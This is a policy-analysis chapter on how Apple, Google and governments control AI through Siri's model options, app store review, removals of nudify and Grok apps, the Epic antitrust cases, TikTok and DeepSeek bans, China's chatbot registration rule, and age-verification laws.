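iPhone owners can already send some questions to another company's assistant. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, explains that in the June test version of the Siri app, a long press on the text box opened a menu with both assistants. Siri was the default, and ChatGPT was the only alternative.

Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported in May that Apple planned to let people choose outside models for tasks such as writing and making images, and was working on something similar for Siri. Apple didn't mention this at its June conference, although the test software already contained code for it. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* suggests that the dispute with the EU and a threatened lawsuit from OpenAI would have made an announcement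 awkward, and that Apple wanted Siri AI to stand on its own first. The article considers this explanation likely, but Apple hasn't confirmed it.

In September, a developer known as pdfu found two mechanisms in iOS 27 and the matching Mac software. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that the first, Model Delegation, lets an assistant such as Claude appear as an extension of Siri, as ChatGPT does. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes a demonstration on a Mac in which pdfu chose Claude from Siri's menu and asked for a reminder. Claude interpreted the request, but Siri created the reminder because that required access to one of Apple's own apps. Claude could make a spreadsheet file by itself, which Siri couldn't yet do.

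The second mechanism goes further by replacing the server model behind Siri with another company's model, which then determines what Siri says or does. The substitute model receives Siri's instructions and the definitions of Siri's tools. The user still sees and hears Siri, and Siri still carries out any action on the device. Of the six settings, this changes the first and leaves Apple in charge of most of the rest.

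With the second mechanism, a parent who chose Claude to answer the question about paracetamol would get Anthropic's model with Apple's system prompt, and the model could behave quite differently than it does in the Claude app. Anthropic's prompt might make it ask for the child's weight before discussing doses, while Apple's might make it give a short answer next to a picture of the medicine. If the answer was bad, each company could reasonably blame the other. Model Delegation seems to leave the outside assistant with more control, but that assistant still depends on Siri for tasks in Apple's apps.

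Apple has a decent argument for keeping the same instructions and tools for every model. Users would get consistent behaviour whichever model they chose, and an outside model wouldn't need direct control of the phone. But users could mistake a choice of model for a choice of assistant. Someone who switched models because Siri refused too many questions might find that the new one refused them too, if the refusals came from Apple's prompt or filters.

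Neither mechanism appears to have reached ordinary users. On 15 September, *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), a German report, and TechSpot both said that they were not publicly accessible. The late October update brought more languages to Siri AI, but the summary of the main changes in *Everything new in iOS 27.2* (Pandey, 2026) doesn't include a choice of outside models. The code listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a possible provider, according to pdfu, but Apple had not confirmed any such arrangement. Companies often abandon features they have built and tested, so the code is better evidence that Apple could offer these features than that it will.

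The Digital Markets Act duty behind the Android decision gives outside assistants access to the phone's features. Apple could comply with such a duty while keeping its own model inside Siri. TechSpot expects the Act to force Apple to offer several models because it believes the Act requires this of built-in chatbots, which overstates the law.

Apple has also made it harder to go without an assistant. MacRumors reported in October that macOS 27, the new Mac software, no longer has a single switch for turning off Apple Intelligence. An independent developer released RemoveMacAI, a command-line tool that disables Apple Intelligence and deletes the downloaded models, which frees more than 12 gigabytes on some Macs. The research on search defaults suggests that few people are likely to use it.

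### Apps that use the phone's own model

The same settings affect apps unrelated to Siri. For example, a recipe-summarising app can use Apple's Foundation Models framework to run the iPhone's on-device model instead of paying for a server. The developer writes the instructions and supplies the tools, while Apple provides the model and checks prompts and answers with its guardrails. If a guardrail blocks a prompt or answer, the app receives an error instead of an answer.

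Apple also has a separate set of acceptable-use requirements for this framework, cited in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on AI built into operating systems. Developers who use the version of Google's Gemini Nano model built into the Chrome browser must similarly accept Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. These policies let Apple and Google limit what other companies' apps do with a model even when it runs entirely on the user's device.

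Developers can avoid this dependence by supplying their own model. Apple provides another framework, Core AI, for running such models on its devices. A developer who finds Apple's guardrails too strict for a crime-writing app, for example, could use Core AI to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. But the app would take up more storage, and the developer would have to maintain the model and its safety measures. Apple could also still refuse to allow the app in its store.

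### Phones sold in China

Phone makers sometimes use different models in different countries. When Samsung launched the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, the Chinese version used Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, for tasks such as summarising text, while versions sold elsewhere used Google's Gemini for them. The phone and the feature looked much the same to the user.

Apple has also looked for a Chinese partner, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple had chosen to use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. That month, the journalist Mark Gurman reported that Apple planned to keep its own on-device models there and add a layer of Alibaba software that could censor their output to satisfy the government. Under that plan, an iPhone bought in Shanghai might refuse to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre that the same AI model would answer on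 an iPhone bought in New York.

For its Chinese phones, Samsung replaced Gemini with Ernie, while Apple reportedly planned to add a separate filter. When a government forbids a new topic, a filter is easier to adjust because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Replacing the model can also change answers on subjects that censors don't care about, since Ernie and Gemini learned from different data. Chinese rules on registering AI services help explain why foreign phone makers need local partners, but the phone maker still chooses the partner and decides how deeply to integrate the partner's software. These were launch features and early plans, so they are better evidence of how such a system works than of what a Chinese iPhone would refuse today.

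### How much the settings change answers

Evidence on the size of these effects is thin. Apple's comparisons of its models measure quality, not political slant or refusals, and Apple employed the graders. The leaked prompt shows what Siri's instructions are, but not how Siri would answer without them.

In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes running the same 50 test cases on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max with the same app, prompt, tool, data and test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 16 called the tool far more often. Each call added text to the session, and some runs exceeded the limit of roughly 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The iPhone 16 completed only 30 of the 50 cases.

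The newer phone may have been running Apple's larger on-device model, which could explain the difference, but the developer's test can't confirm this. It covered one app on unfinished software, and it measured whether tasks were completed, not what the assistant told people. Even so, it suggests that results from a single phone may not apply to "the iPhone's AI" in general.

A good audit would put the same questions to one model through several products. Researchers could ask GPT-5.6 a few hundred questions about medicine, politics and shopping in the ChatGPT app, and then through OpenAI's API with no added system prompt. They would have to repeat each question, because a model can answer differently each time. They would also have to turn off web search and personal data in some runs to separate their effects from the system prompt's. If Apple releases the mechanism for replacing Siri's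 server model, researchers could add Siri to the comparison and measure how much Apple's instructions change the answers of another company's model.

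## App store review, removal and ranking of AI apps

Siri comes with the iPhone, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok need approval from Apple to enter the App Store and from Google to enter Google Play. Both companies have strict rules about AI apps but enforce them unevenly, partly because they receive only the app, and the model behind it usually runs on the developer's servers.

### Getting an AI app approved

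A developer first opens an account and identifies itself to the store. The February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* requires this information to be truthful and up to date, and allows only certain organisations to offer some kinds of app. For example, a drug dosage calculator must come from an organisation such as a hospital, a university or the drug's manufacturer, unless a medicines regulator has approved it. The rule doesn't mention chatbots, which can calculate the same doses.

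The developer then submits the app with a description, privacy information and a way for reviewers to log in. Apple's most specific rule on AI requires an app to disclose where it will share personal data, "including with third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that Apple kept rejecting an app under this rule despite every improvement. Another post, *My App Review Rejection*, quotes a similar notice from Apple, which the developer found too generic to act on. Google introduced a matching rule for Android in July 2026, according to *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide by QAwerk, which sells compliance testing.

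Apple requires apps to ask users for permission before sharing their personal data with third-party AI. Reviewers can check this fairly easily, because they can see whether an app asks. An app that sends a diary entry to OpenAI for a summary has to ask, while one that uses Apple's on-device model doesn't, because the entry never leaves the phone. There is a sound privacy reason for this difference, but it also benefits Apple by giving developers a reason to choose its model.

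Rules on what an AI produces are harder to check. Apple holds developers responsible for any chatbot they offer in an app, and requires a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it and a way to block abusive users. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires developers to prevent their apps from generating restricted content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. A reviewer can quickly confirm that an app has a report button, but that doesn't show how well its filter works.

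Developers also fill in a questionnaire that determines the app's age rating. According to Apple's news roundup *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, the questionnaire has covered virtual companions since 16 November 2026, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to answer. An app whose companion engages users in sexual or romantic content is rated at least 18+. The rating depends on an honest answer, but some honest developers may not know how to answer, since a general chatbot might play a romantic partner if a user asks it to.

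### Why reviewers see so little

In June 2026, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that developers were sending the App Store well over 1,000 submissions an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. In 2021, Apple told a court that about 500 people reviewed roughly 100,000 submissions a week. If Apple still had 500 reviewers working 40 hours a week, they could spend about seven minutes on each submission. Apple has probably hired more people and automated more of the work since 2021. Google (2024) described using language models to scan submissions and flag possible problems for its staff.

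Giving app store reviewers more time to test a chatbot would help only a little. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. A reviewer who tries 20 prompts has about a 2% chance of seeing one. If the app's users send a million prompts a day, they will get about 1,000 dangerous answers.

The developer can also change the model after approval. Apple's guidelines forbid hidden features and forbid apps from downloading code that changes what they do. Neither rule clearly applies when a developer replaces a model on its own server, because the program on the phone stays the same. The developer might even make an important change unintentionally, for example by switching to a cheaper model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

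Stores rely mostly on developers' promises, a small sample of the app's answers, and complaints, which arrive after the harm. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* describes a working paper on almost 500 companion apps by researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University. Grace Brigham, one of the researchers, said the apps seemed to rely mainly on reports from affected people to stop users from copying a real person's likeness. But someone whose former partner has turned them into a chatbot is unlikely to know there is anything to report.

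### Search results and advertisements

Apple and Google also decide which apps come first in search results and which queries their stores suggest as a user types. They sell advertisements in those results. Apple's guidelines forbid developers from manipulating charts, search or reviews, but they don't commit Apple to any particular way of ranking apps.

A store could push an AI app far down the results without removing it. The developer would find this hard to prove, because a low position may simply mean that few people want the app. xAI's claim that Apple ranked Grok unfairly ended in a private settlement, so it didn't clarify how Apple ranks apps. Ranking can also favour apps that the store's own rules ban.

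### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images without their consent. Both stores ban them. Google Play's policy, which 9to5Mac quotes, covers apps that "claim to undress people", even if the developer calls them pranks. Outside investigators kept finding such apps throughout 2026.

| Month in 2026 | Who looked | What they found | Apple's response |
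|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project, a research group | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store | Removed at least 28 |
| April | The same group, using the stores' search tools | About 38 apps across both stores | Declined to comment |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | Five apps on Google Play and eight on the App Store | Removed three |
| November | The magazine WIRED | More than 400 linked apps and websites | Removed 19 |

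The January counts come from the *TTP Report* (2026) by Campaign for Accountability, the nonprofit that runs the Tech Transparency Project. People had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times, and the apps had earned over $117 million, of which Apple and Google took a share, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Apple listed some of them as suitable for children as young as four. Both companies asked the investigators for their list of apps, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. The figure of at least 28 removals comes from AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*.

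In April, the investigators searched the stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". Nearly 40% of the top results were apps that could make sexualised images of women, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). When they searched the App Store for "deepfake", the first result was a paid advertisement for a face-swapping app. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* adds that the stores often suggested searches that led to more nudify apps, and that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors.

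These counts can't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the investigators searched in different ways. Revenue is also hard to estimate. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a later Tech Transparency Project estimate of $3.9 billion in revenue from such apps. That total includes Grok, whose subscribers mostly pay for other things, so it is a poor measure of what people spend on fake nudes. The $122 million in lifetime revenue that the group reported in April is a better measure, although it covers only the apps its searches found.

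In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove the apps, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays TechCrunch, adds that Chiu warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to contact the city. Apple replied that it had removed three apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

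#### Apps that hide from reviewers

The network that WIRED uncovered was much harder to spot. Its apps claimed to offer everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. According to WIRED, as quoted in Tsai (2026), *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, a newly installed app sent a server details such as the user's language and where the user had come from. The server then selected either the harmless version or the explicit one. Clicking an advertisement on a Meta platform before installing the app seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version.

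An Apple reviewer who opened such an app normally could have tested it for hours and seen only language lessons. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced it to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

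Apple had tightened its rules about two weeks earlier, according to *Apple updates App Store rules* (Moon, 2026). Developers must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Another new guideline covers apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change after approval. Apple acknowledged that it had long banned nudify apps and hidden features. It also said it had blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety issues the previous year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

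Tsai, a Mac developer, argues that review can't stop apps that change after approval and that Apple can only punish the developers afterwards. This is mostly true of the network WIRED reported on, though Apple could catch more of these apps by installing them as ordinary users do, through advertisements and from many countries. It doesn't excuse the April results, which anyone at Apple or Google could have found by searching for "undress".

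General image editors are harder to police than either kind of app because they have legitimate uses, such as putting a friend's face on a film poster. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. They found that 109 could produce fake nudes of a real person, and another 16 blocked only some of the attempts. A store that wants to keep such apps has to test how each one responds to harmful requests, and test again whenever the developer changes the model.

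### The demand to remove X and Grok

In January 2026, users of X were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026), a summary that draws on work by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that there were millions of these images. Three Democratic senators called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores immediately and keep them out until Elon Musk dealt with the problem, according to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office.

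Neither Apple nor Google removed X or Grok. Apple said little in public, but it later described its actions in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. Apple had found that both apps violated its guidelines, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) reports that when Apple reviewed xAI's updates, it judged X to have largely fixed its problems but rejected the update to Grok. Apple warned that it could remove Grok unless xAI made further changes, and approved the app only after a second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Google's dealings with xAI are less well documented.

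xAI changed Grok in stages. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes the changes as confusing and notes that users could easily get around some of them. It remains unclear what xAI altered between the version of Grok that Apple rejected and the one it approved.

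Apple's pressure probably caused some of the changes to the Grok app. Apple refused an update, warned xAI of the consequence, and approved the app only after xAI made further changes. This account comes from Apple, which was writing to senators who had accused it of doing too little. The case that Apple's pressure changed X is weaker. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations that same month, and some countries blocked Grok, so xAI had other strong reasons to act. Apple's approval also doesn't show that the abuse stopped. Someone would have needed to test that by trying the same set of requests before and after each update.

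Removing Grok would also have been a much bigger step than removing an unknown nudify app. Grok has many harmless uses, and people who had already installed it could generally have kept it. xAI was already suing Apple over its treatment of Grok, and a ban might have given Musk's lawyers another argument. These are understandable reasons for caution, but they mean a powerful developer may get a second chance where a small one loses its account.

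In June, Apple added a similar procedure to its guidelines, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). If Apple finds banned content in an app, it will ask the developer to remove the content and provide a plan to improve. Apple may then remove the app until the developer shows improvement, and serious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal.

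### Appeals against removal

A developer who disagrees with a rejection or removal can appeal, but Apple decides the appeal. If Apple closes the developer's account, every app in it disappears from the store. Under the guidelines, the developer can submit a written improvement plan, and Apple may restore the account once it has confirmed the changes.

Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review and wrote many of its guidelines, has criticised how it works now. Tsai quotes him describing an AI photo app developer who lost their account over alleged dishonest behaviour. Apple's notice gave no app, version, date or screenshot, so the developer couldn't tell what to dispute. Shoemaker says he kept the rules vague on purpose, so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors couldn't look for loopholes. But he thinks vague rules are fair only if reviewers tell developers what they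 saw.

Shoemaker also says that a separate fraud team used to decide these cases, but that since about mid-2026 reviewers have closed accounts themselves with no apparent oversight. If so, a reviewer frustrated by a developer's repeated submissions may also decide whether that developer is a fraud. Shoemaker left Apple years ago and is judging from the notices developers receive, so Apple may have internal checks he can't see. Even so, stricter enforcement against fake-nude apps will catch some honest developers of AI photo tools, and they need to know the evidence against them to correct a mistake.

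### Security and commissions in the Epic cases

Apple and Google say that control over their stores protects users. It also earns them commissions, traditionally up to 30% of digital purchases in apps, including subscriptions to AI services. In August 2020, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, added its own payment system to the game. Apple and Google removed *Fortnite* from their stores, and Epic sued them both. American courts then examined both motives for controlling the stores.

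In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims against Apple. She accepted that human review of every app improves security, particularly against scams that automated scans may miss, and that Apple's closed system gives buyers an alternative to Android. An appeals court largely upheld her ruling in 2023. Epic had proposed that Apple let other stores distribute apps after a basic security check, as it does on the Mac, but failed to show that this would work as well.

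The judge did not accept all of Apple's claims about security. Craig Federighi, the software chief, had testified that malware on the Mac was a serious problem, but he had no data comparing it with malware on the iPhone. She wrote that he seemed to be "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument". She also found that Apple had not justified its 30% commission. In messages in the trial record, an Apple fraud engineer compared App Review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. That comparison fits what investigators found in 2026, though a weak review process may still be better than none.

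In December 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps and the handling of payments in them. Google had made deals with phone makers and developers that discouraged rival stores, whereas Apple had kept the iPhone closed from the start. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play for three years and give them access to Play's catalogue of apps. He also barred Google from requiring developers to use its payment system and from paying them to release apps on Play first or exclusively.

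Donato let Google screen the rival stores for security and harmful content, but Google had to prove that its measures were "strictly necessary and narrowly tailored". This reverses the burden in the Apple case, where Epic had to show that a less restrictive system would protect users equally well. The difference could matter for AI because, if a store rejected a rival's assistant on safety grounds, the rival would find it very hard to prove the rejection unnecessary when the store holds most of the evidence. An appeals court upheld Donato's order in July 2025. Epic and Google agreed to settle that November and asked him to change some of the order's terms.

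Gonzalez Rogers did rule against Apple on one point, under California law. She ordered it to let developers tell users about cheaper ways to pay outside the app. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links to outside websites but charged up to 27% on the resulting purchases and showed users a full-screen warning. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt. Internal messages showed employees trying to make the warning more alarming, and one wrote that executives would love the phrase "external website" because it sounded scary. Apple did not in fact protect purchases on other websites, but it was also using the warning to protect its commission.

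She barred Apple from charging any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but said Apple could seek some payment. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear Apple's challenge, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Get High Court Review Of Epic Case Sanctions*. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports Apple's argument that a court shouldn't punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order. If Apple wins on that point, judges who want a store to treat outside AI services fairly will have to list the forbidden fees and warnings in advance.

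## Government orders carried out through app stores and operating systems

A government that wants to stop people from using an app can act against its developer, its users or the companies that distribute it. Distributors are usually the easiest target. Apple and Google run the official stores on almost every phone outside China, and when Apple removes an app from its Italian store, new users can no longer install it from there. Both companies also have staff and revenue in most countries, so they could not claim to be beyond the reach of Italian law. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek did claim this in January 2025, when it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

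Governments can act through app stores and operating systems by statute, regulatory order or informal pressure. A statute sets out the duty and the penalty in public before anyone breaks it. A regulatory order applies existing law to a particular company, which can usually challenge the order in court. Informal pressure, known in the United States as jawboning, involves officials asking or threatening a company without issuing an order. The app's developer may then have nothing to appeal against, because the store can present the app's removal as its own decision.

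Removing an app from a store stops new installations and updates. Installed copies normally keep working, at least until they need an update, and the removal doesn't affect the developer's website.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024, the United States passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It gave ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance did not sell in time, app stores could no longer distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and internet hosting companies could no longer support it. The government feared that China could use the app to collect data on Americans and to influence what they watched.

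A store or hosting company faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American who accessed, maintained or updated TikTok because of its violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. If 10 million Americans updated TikTok through Apple's store, Apple could owe $50 billion, more than half its profit for the 2024 financial year. That is a large risk to take for one free app. TikTok's users faced no penalty, so the government had to watch only a handful of companies instead of 170 million people.

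On 17 January 2025, two days before the TikTok ban took effect, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices accepted that preventing China from collecting Americans' data justified the law, even if it affected speech.

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores on the night of 18 January, and TikTok shut down its own service. The service returned the next day, after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised not to punish the companies that supported it. People who had already installed TikTok could use it again, but nobody could download or update it from the two stores until 13 February. Hosting companies such as Oracle had resumed work because of Trump's promise, while Apple and Google waited for written assurances from the Justice Department.

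President Joe Biden declined to enforce the ban on TikTok in his last days in office, as Tech Policy Press' *US Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Law That May Result in Ban* (2025) reported. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the delay until a group of mostly American investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026.

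The law was very effective for a few weeks, since the two largest app stores obeyed it before anyone had been fined. It then gave the president power that Congress had not intended. For almost a year, Apple, Google and Oracle did something the statute forbade, relying on the administration's word that they would not be penalized. The Justice Department wrote to them that it was giving up its claims for good, but a company that relies on such a promise has a strong reason not to annoy the president. A clear statute can therefore create informal pressure if the penalty is enormous and officials choose when to apply it.

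The same law could reach some AI apps. It covers other apps from ByteDance, which also makes the chatbot Doubao. The president can add apps from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only if the apps let users see content that other users post. An ordinary chatbot such as DeepSeek's answers each person privately, so it probably doesn't qualify. Congress would have to pass a new law or change this one to ban it in the same way.

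### How three countries acted against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's download charts in January 2025. It stored users' data in China, and data protection authorities in several countries began asking what happened to that data.

| Country | Date | Legal basis | Effect on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law | Both stores had stopped offering it a day earlier |
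| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Recommendation under the Personal Information Protection Act, which DeepSeek accepted | No new downloads; installed copies and the website still worked |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Notice to Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal online content | The stores had to review the notice and decide for themselves |

The Italian authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and where it stored it. The Garante found the reply completely inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from the stores between the request and the order, so the order can't have caused its removal, but the investigation probably did.

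South Korea's case had the clearest result. Its regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending data, including users' prompts, to a company affiliated with ByteDance without users' consent. DeepSeek said it stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and downloads resumed less than three weeks later. Losing access to new Korean users for ten weeks may have encouraged DeepSeek to cooperate, but it had already agreed to the suspension and might have changed its practices anyway.

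Germany's approach left much more of the decision to the app stores. In May, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet European standards for sending data to China, stop sending it, or withdraw the app. When DeepSeek did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, anyone can send such a notice, and the platform must assess it promptly and fairly. Kamp's notice carried the authority of a regulator who had concluded that the app broke the law, but it wasn't an order, so Apple and Google had to decide a difficult question about Chinese surveillance law themselves. Neither publicly committed to removing the app.

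App stores were a sensible place to act on these complaints, which concerned what the app did with personal data, but removing the app would have been a poor way to restrict the model itself. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so an American or European company can run one on its own servers without sending anything to China. An Italian who lost access to DeepSeek's app could still use a DeepSeek model through another company's app.

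### China's registration rule

China also uses app stores to control AI models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements cover general chatbots.

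About two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store, according to press counts at the time. Many gave access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI does not offer in China. Apple told developers that such apps needed a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A separate rule soon required all apps to register with that ministry, and Apple began asking developers for a registration number before listing a new app.

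The assessment covers a model's output. A technical document that Chinese standards officials issued in February 2024 tells developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The document's list of risks includes discrimination and false information, but it begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

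Under the Chinese system, the developer and the regulator examine the model, and the store only checks that the app has the required paperwork. This avoids the main weakness of app review, where a reviewer can try only a few prompts. A government could use the same arrangement to test whether chatbots help people make weapons. China uses it for some ordinary safety goals and also to prevent chatbots from criticising the Communist Party, and the store does the same check in both cases.

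The national internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The rule has kept foreign chatbots out without preventing a large domestic market. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules, including apps and the small programs that run inside other apps.

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese app stores have also had to ask every developer whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check how the app labels that content. The Chinese state can punish a store that doesn't ask, whereas Apple's rules about AI, described in the last section, mostly rest on the company's own policies.

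### Age checks in stores and operating systems

American states are requiring app stores to find out how old their users are. Supporters argue that parents could then deal with one company instead of dozens of apps. Meta and other social media companies also support these laws, which would shift much of the work to Apple and Google.

The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to put each new account holder into one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Every user under 18 needs a linked guardian who approves downloads and purchases, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*. The store also tells developers which band a user is in.

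Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door and require a parent's consent before a child could enter or buy a book. In May 2026, an appeals court lifted the block after finding that Texas was likely to show that he had been wrong, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. On 6 July, Justice Samuel Alito declined to restore the block. His one-sentence orders give little indication of how the Supreme Court would rule on the law itself. The law stayed in force while the lower courts continued to hear the case.

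| Law | Who has the main duty | How it establishes age | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | App stores | Verification, plus a parent's consent to each download or purchase by a minor | In force since the appeals court's May 2026 decision, while litigation continues |
| Utah | App stores | Much the same as Texas | Passed in March 2025, originally with its main duties starting in May 2026 |
| California | Operating-system owners, with duties for developers | The person setting up the device enters the user's age or date of birth | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

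California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires much less proof. A parent who sets up a tablet enters the child's age, and the operating system gives apps that request it an age band, not the exact date of birth. Nobody has to show an identity card, so Apple and Google hold less sensitive information. But if a father sets up the tablet with his own date of birth and later gives it to his daughter, apps that request her age band will be told she is an adult.

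In May 2025, Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a bill in Congress that would create a nationwide system like Texas's.

#### Whether the checks reach chatbots

All three state laws cover AI apps, though none is mainly about AI. A 15-year-old in Texas who wants to download ChatGPT needs a parent's approval, as they would for a weather app. OpenAI also learns that the user is 13 to 15 and can apply its rules for teenagers.

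California's law may do more, because developers who receive an age signal can't claim not to know the user's age. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to take extra precautions with users they know to be minors. For example, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Once the age signals begin, a company told that a user is 14 will find it very hard to avoid these duties.

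The checks don't cover every way of using a chatbot. The Texan teenager can open ChatGPT's website in a browser without going through the app store. Gemini or Siri may already be on the phone, so requiring approval for downloads does little to restrict them. A parent might refuse ChatGPT and leave the child with Gemini, which could be just as unsuitable. This gives Google an advantage that the legislature probably didn't intend. An age signal from the operating system could also reach preinstalled assistants, but it would still depend on the age the parent entered.

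Age checks also reduce privacy. Apple has objected that the Texas law makes people hand over sensitive information even if they only want an app for the weather or sports results. The objection is self-interested but fair, since a law aimed at a few risky apps requires checks on everybody. If each chatbot company asked for its own proof of age instead, copies of someone's passport could end up in many more places. California's law reduces both problems by accepting weaker evidence of age.

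### Detecting nudity on the device

British ministers have proposed that operating systems should block nude images for children. In a strategy on violence against women and girls published in December 2025, the government said it wanted to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view such images. It planned to work with technology companies to build detection into devices, but did not at that stage require them to do so.

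An AI model on the phone would estimate how likely an image is to contain nudity and block or blur it above a certain score. Apple's Communication Safety feature already does a limited version of this, blurring nude pictures on children's accounts in Messages and some other apps. The phone does the analysis, so Apple doesn't see the images. A version built into the whole operating system could also cover the camera and other companies' apps. Adults would presumably have to prove their age to turn it off, so the proposal depends on the same kind of age checks as the American laws.

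A detector of this kind could catch some images that app review misses, because the phone would examine the picture rather than the program that made it. It could flag a fake nude from a disguised language app, a website or Grok, but only if the picture appeared on a protected device. The detector wouldn't stop a man from making a fake nude of a colleague on his own phone once he had proved that he was an adult.

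Even an accurate detector would often make mistakes. If a phone checks 1,000 harmless images a day and the detector is wrong about one in 1,000, the user will lose about one harmless image a day. Holiday photographs taken on a beach are more likely to be lost than pictures of cars.

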